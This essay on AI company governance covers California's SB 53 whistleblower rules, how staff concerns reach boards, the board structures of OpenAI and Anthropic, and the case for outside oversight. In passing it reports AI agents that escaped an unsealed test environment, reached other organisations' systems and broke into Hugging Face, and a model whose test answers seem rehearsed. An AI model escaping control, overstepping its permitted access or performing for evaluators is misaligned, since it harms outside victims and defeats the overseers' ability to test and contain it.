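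Other people have taken their concerns to the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants. A criticism this broad is not about any one release that a committee could halt, which may be one reason someone would make it in a magazine.

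### What whistleblower law protects

California's main law on advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from a catastrophic risk.

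The Act defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as help to make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision or escape its developer's control. Someone who noticed the agents' message board in May could hardly have claimed reasonable cause to believe it would lead to harm on this scale.

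The Act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models might not qualify. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues who can investigate. It does not list outside evaluators or journalists, so it might not protect an employee dismissed for what he told METR.

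A second part of the Act suits hard-to-state concerns better. Large developers must give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, and to use it, an employee only has to believe "in good faith" that the information indicates such a danger or violation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report, so a report about the chief executive would go to the other directors.

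"Good faith" is an easier standard to meet than "reasonable cause" because it depends on the employee's sincerity, but she must still believe that the information points to a specific and substantial danger or a violation. The engineer who would not release a model because its answers seem rehearsed might say only that she doesn't know whether it is dangerous. Reports can also take up to a quarter to reach the directors, so one from mid-May could lawfully have waited until August, after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

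An employee may find it easier to point to a broken rule than to a danger, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to comply with the Act and European rules. Not For Private Gain argues that it is weaker than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and mostly covers models released to the public. If so, an employee who sees OpenAI break a promise that appears only in the older document may have no violation to report. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. No one has tested whether a chief executive's false statement to directors would count.

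Other laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. California's general whistleblower statute requires reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation. The European Union's directive covers "reasonable suspicions" as well as facts, but only about breaches of EU law that have happened or are very likely to happen. These laws may not protect an engineer who reports worries about a model's release, because the release may be legal.

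Federal accounting law is a better model. Since 2002, it has required the audit committee of every company listed on a US stock exchange to set up a way for employees to submit "concerns" about "questionable" accounting, confidentially and anonymously. Employees do not have to allege a crime or a disaster, and directors, rather than managers, are responsible for the procedure. An AI company could set up a similar procedure for safety concerns without waiting for a new law.

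### Channels at other companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI should also have the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, but they have published less about how concerns reach directors. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer regularly told the board about substantial cases, and reports about the officer's own conduct could go to directors. Because the channel was for breaches of the policy, it did not clearly cover an engineer's unease about a model that had passed its tests.

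In their 2025 safety frameworks, Google DeepMind and Meta left decisions about dangerous models mainly to management, through internal councils at Google DeepMind and a leadership team at Meta. xAI's framework from the same year mentioned protection for employees who report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Each company may have better private channels than these documents describe. They all have reason to want such channels, because models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to other organisations' systems after someone accidentally ran them without a sealed environment, according to Not For Private Gain.

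### Direct access, advisers and noise

Letting staff take concerns straight to directors bypasses managers who might block them, but those managers also filter out mistakes. Suppose staff at a company raise 100 concerns a year, of which five are sound, and each concern passes through three managers. Each manager passes on 70% of the sound concerns that reach them and 30% of the unfounded ones. If the concerns go instead to an adviser who works for the board, the adviser passes on 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unfounded ones. Directors or their experts then spend ten hours on each concern they receive.

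| How concerns reach the board | Sound concerns heard | Unfounded concerns heard | Share that are sound | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through three managers | 1.7 | 2.6 | 40% | 43 |
| Directly | 5 | 95 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Through one adviser | 4 | 19 | 17% | 230 |

The managers save the board a lot of time but lose two-thirds of the sound concerns. They lose more when a concern threatens a release they are responsible for. If each manager passes on only half of the sound concerns, the board hears fewer than one a year. With direct access, the board receives every sound concern, but part-time directors cannot spend 1,000 hours on them and would probably start to ignore what they receive. The adviser does best in this example, even counting an extra hour to screen each of the 100 concerns. The figures are invented, and the advantage depends on the adviser being technically competent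 and having no stake in the release.

Managers can fairly object that a head of safety whose staff go straight to directors may lose authority over the team, and may share less with the board if every doubt leads to an inquiry. An employee who lost a technical argument can also present it as a safety concern. The board can reduce both problems by asking the adviser to get the manager's answer before a concern goes further, unless the concern is about that manager. It should also limit what a concern can trigger, as hospitals do under Martha's Rule.

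Outside evaluators face less pressure from managers than staff do, but they need access to see what staff see. Altman promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot includes a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises and rules for talking to employees, publishing results and settling disputes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the access appears much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

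OpenAI has a legitimate reason to restrict some of evaluators' access, because they could leak model weights or research secrets. But an evaluator who sees only what the company has selected will mostly find problems the company already knew to look for. Evaluators may also soften their criticism because they want the company to invite them back. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could reduce these problems by choosing some of the evaluators itself, setting their questions and receiving their findings at the same time as management.

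A board can also test, with little effort, whether concerns reach it. Every few months, it could ask a trusted employee to mention a harmless, prearranged worry to a manager, then check how long the worry takes to reach the directors and how much of its original content remains. If it never arrives, the board should not be reassured by hearing no other worries.

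## Can the board of an AI company make its decision hold?

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but they took him back because nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. A board that acts on a safety concern needs the right to decide and enough support to keep the decision in force. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their rules about who decides, but those rules do little to ensure that staff, investors and suppliers will accept the board's decisions.

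### OpenAI's two boards

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the for-profit company in the October 2025 restructuring, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It controls the company through a special class of shares, regardless of the size of that stake. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove them, and the memorandum does not require it to give a reason. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself, change its mission or give other shares a vote on directors.

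The company's directors could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. If they refused, the Foundation could replace them with people who would. The attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to choose directors, but not before a dismissal. Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A cautious lawyer might read that phrase to include replacing several directors at once, which would slow the Foundation down.

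The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors is weaker than it looks, because many of the same people sit on both boards. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano each sit on only one, as the two states required. Directors on both boards who had just voted to keep the chief executive would be unlikely to replace themselves over that vote. The overlap has one advantage, because most Foundation directors see the company's papers and don't have to persuade a separate group. But Ellen Aprill, a law professor interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said of directors with seats on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum requires these directors to take annual training on their duties, and the company's own compliance officer helps to provide it.

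When deciding on safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions the two states obtained. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the group called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

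This rule may not cover dismissing a chief executive. WilmerHale found that the 2023 board acted because of a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety. If a future board removed a chief executive for misleading it, shareholders could argue that the decision was not about safety and that the directors should have considered the cost to investors. Directors can prepare for this argument by recording, before they vote, which safety decisions depend on what the chief executive tells them.

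### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). They have little say in how the company is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the listing, describes how the votes are divided among several groups.

| Holder | What it votes on |
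|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| The seven co-founders, through one shared company | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the other directors |
| Public shareholders | The remaining 49.9% |
| Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

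The trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, enough to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, if all four agree. But one of those seats was empty in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left the trust's directors with three of the six votes, one short of a majority. To dismiss Amodei, they would have needed a vote from Amodei himself, his sister Daniela, who is the company's president, or Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The rules at the time also let the chief executive break ties.

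If the trust's directors hesitated to dismiss the chief executive, the trustees could replace them, and the founders' share carries no vote on those seats. The founders could still keep a dismissed chief executive on the board, because they control the election of the other three directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and the employees together can also overrule the trust. If he is right, a staff revolt like OpenAI's could give the founders the votes they need to do so, in addition to threatening the company with mass resignations.

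Anthropic has said that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so they can drop a colleague at the end of a term without showing cause. Removing a trustee mid-term would depend on the trust agreement, which loops described as private. If the agreement doesn't cover removal, a court would have to decide, and the du Pont case shows that courts can be hard to persuade.

The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) noted when Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined them. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other three as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty in late October. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.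 Its members are probably better able to judge whether a chief executive is being candid than whether an engineer is right to distrust a model.

The trustees also have to act mostly through the directors they choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, says that the trust can stop company decisions, though this may apply only to some decisions. It is also unclear who at Anthropic has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule in the prospectus that leaves this to the board. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides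 whether a model is safe enough to release, but the SSC can halt the release.

Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, even on safety questions. OpenAI's rule is stricter as written, but Anthropic's directors could still justify a costly delay because the law doesn't specify how much weight to give each of these interests.

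The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their shared company for 90 days. Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove directors of such boards only for cause. This would protect directors who had dismissed a popular chief executive, but it could also hinder the trust from removing its own directors, unless the company's charter lets it do so freely. For now, Daniela Amodei sits on the board's nominating and governance committee. Most listed companies must keep executives off that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

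### Companies with a controlling founder

The other large American developers have no body like the trust or the Foundation. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta and holds a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which owns xAI, and has long held most of SpaceX's votes. Either man can replace the directors, so even if the board has the formal power to dismiss him, it can use that power only with his consent.

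Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, in 2025, but neither is chief executive. The board could dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as long as the founders did not object. A director with a concern that is hard to put into words would therefore need to convince two people outside management, which is easier than convincing the person under suspicion.

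At these companies, a delayed release is a more realistic aim than a dismissal. A controlling founder may agree to a month of extra tests even though he could overrule the board, particularly if directors are prepared to resign and explain why.

### How support changes the action threshold

Directors should be surer of their concern when they expect others to reverse their decision. In the earlier example, removing a chief executive does 80 units of good if the concern is sound and 50 units of harm if it is not. Suppose that a removal that others force the board to undo does 20 units of harm in either case, through lost staff and lost credibility. Let r be the probability that the removal lasts. Then

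B = 80r − 20(1 − r)

C = 50r + 20(1 − r)

and the action threshold, C / (B + C), is (20 + 30r) / 130r.

| Chance that the removal lasts | How likely the concern must be |
|---|---|
| 100% | 38% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 25% | 85% |
| 20% or less | No probability is high enough |

Directors who are 60% sure would lose 8 units on average if the removal had a 25% chance of lasting, and gain 23 units if it had a 90% chance. These figures are invented, but they show that preparation can matter as much as better evidence. Raising the chance that the removal lasts from 25% to 50% lowers how sure directors need to be by 31 percentage points, whereas raising it from 90% to 100% lowers this by less than two. So a board needs enough support to make reversal unlikely, but not everyone's agreement.

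### Staff, investors and suppliers

Employees have the most immediate power, because they can leave within days and competitors will hire them. If the company is listed, a dismissal that lowers the share price reduces the value of their shares the same day. But employees who have already sold shares have less to lose, and may be readier to leave or to wait and see. A board could offer key staff a bonus for staying six months under whoever is in charge. The bonus should not depend on supporting the board, or staff will reasonably see it as a bribe.

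Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so they cannot vote out Anthropic's directors, but Anthropic still depends on them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If a long delay made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose money it was counting on. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the listing at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. With that much cash, Anthropic could easily survive a one-month delay, but if its board fell out with a major supplier, that supplier would be hard to replace.

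Directors should find out what the company's financing and computing contracts allow the other party to do if the chief executive leaves or revenue falls. They can ask about this as part of a routine risk review. If a contract lets a supplier withdraw when a named person leaves, the board should try to renegotiate it long before it has any doubts about that person.

### What to prepare before there is a suspicion

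OpenAI's board lost the support of Murati, its interim chief executive. A board can make this less likely by choosing an emergency successor every year and asking that person to agree in writing to serve at short notice. This need not arouse suspicion, because a board also needs a successor ready in case the chief executive falls ill. Before dismissing the chief executive, the board would still have to ask whether the successor accepts its reasons. If the likely successor is the chief executive's friend or relative, the board needs a second candidate.

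The board also needs to write its explanation before it votes. A listed American company has to report its chief executive's departure within four business days, and journalists usually learn of it much sooner. Directors can draft one version for staff, another for major investors and a third for regulators, then ask a lawyer to challenge all three as a sceptical employee would. If the lawyer keeps asking for an example and the directors can't give one, they will have the same difficulty with staff.

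| What to have ready | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every board seat filled | The chief executive's allies can force a tie |
| A lawyer who works only for the independent directors | The company's lawyers may report to the person under suspicion |
| A successor who has agreed to serve | The interim leader changes sides |
| A summary of what major contracts allow | A supplier's reaction takes directors by surprise |
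| Direct contact with senior staff | Directors misjudge how employees will react |
| A draft explanation with at least one checkable example | Others explain the decision first |

Directors can do all of this except the last without revealing a suspicion, if they do it routinely. Once they have a particular person in mind, each conversation adds to the risk of a leak. If each person they tell has a 5% chance of leaking, the total risk is about 10% with two people and 40% with ten. Shortly before the vote, the board should tell only the few people it needs, such as the successor and a lawyer.

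Preparation can also help directors who are wrong. A faction that has a successor, a lawyer and a good explanation ready is harder to stop. Requiring independent directors to approve the preparations each year gives some protection, because a faction would have to include most of those directors.

### The case for outside oversight

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman, concluded that better preparation would not be enough. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024), they argue that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They write that if any company could have governed itself well, it was OpenAI, with its nonprofit board and public mission. Because self-governance failed there, they want governments to start building effective regulation.

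This argument applies even to strong, honest directors, because a board has to act through a company whose staff own shares, whose investors expect a return and whose competitors will continue if it stops. The people an unsafe model might harm have no vote, and most have never heard of the directors. A regulator doesn't need the employees' approval, and it can impose the same rule on every developer, so staff can't escape a safety requirement by moving to a rival.

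Anthropic's listing documents give this argument some support. Mowshowitz takes them to mean that the company will not slow its most advanced work alone, because it thinks restraint is useless unless the whole industry joins in. Anthropic also tells investors in the documents that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. If a developer with an unusually strong safety mission thinks this, directors elsewhere will find it even harder to hold back a profitable model.

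But one failed dismissal doesn't prove that every such attempt will fail. Toner and McCauley lost their seats in the dispute, so they have an interest in blaming the system. The 2023 board had also prepared badly, and nobody knows whether a board with a committed successor and a persuasive explanation would have held out. Staff did not revolt after either of the two delays that Kolter's committee formally requested. The argument is therefore much stronger against relying on boards to dismiss a popular chief executive than against relying on them at all.

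### What attorneys general have done since

In the October 2025 memorandum, outsiders strengthened a board. OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to object to its restructuring, which gave them unusual bargaining power. They used it to protect the SSC's authority and to get regular access to the company. Senior company executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and some Foundation directors twice a year. OpenAI also promised timely information about its operations. The memorandum can end only if both sides agree, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. But regulators don't have this bargaining power over a company that isn't restructuring.

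On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a "public nuisance". A nuisance claim lets the state challenge a danger to the community even if no law specifically bans the activity. No court has ruled on the allegations.

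The suit shows some powers that a government has and a board may lack. Bonta can subpoena documents and ask a judge to order changes that OpenAI's staff and investors cannot vote down. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also sued the Foundation, which gave its directors a reason to look harder at what the company tells them.

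However, Bonta was responding to hard information, since he sued four months after the attack, when there was already a victim and a public record. The memorandum's meetings did not give him enough information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If that is accurate, even an official with a legal right to information can have less of it than a director who regularly talks to engineers.

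### What outsiders don't know

The main reply to Toner and McCauley is that outside bodies have even less soft information than boards do. An engineer's unease loses detail on its way to the directors, and a regulator is usually one step further away. A director can decide that a chief executive's third misunderstanding was one too many, but a regulator who wants to stop a release has to give reasons that will hold up in court. So if governments made all the decisions, concerns that are hard to put into words might count for less than they do now.

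Governments can get around part of this problem by requiring developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Inconclusive tests would then stop the release, and officials would not need to share the engineer's unease. This works only if regulators know which tests to require, and a model with rehearsed answers might pass all of them.

Governments could also place inspectors inside AI companies, as US regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. Inspectors who spent months with the engineers would form their own impressions and hear things that never reach a written report. But they might grow too friendly with the company or hope to work there later, so governments would need to rotate them.

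Governments should also have to meet a higher standard of proof than boards. If a board acts on a mistaken impression, someone loses a job, usually with severance pay, whereas a government allowed to act on impressions could fine or close a company because officials disliked its owner's politics. Concerns that nobody can prove are therefore safer with directors, provided that the directors can act on them. An outside body can help them do so by supporting a decision that it would not have had the evidence to make itself. For example, before a dismissal, OpenAI's independent directors could tell the attorney general privately what they had seen and which facts they could not publish. The attorney general could then confirm publicly that the directors had given specific reasons, without vouching for those reasons. Staff might still object, but they would know that the board had reasons.
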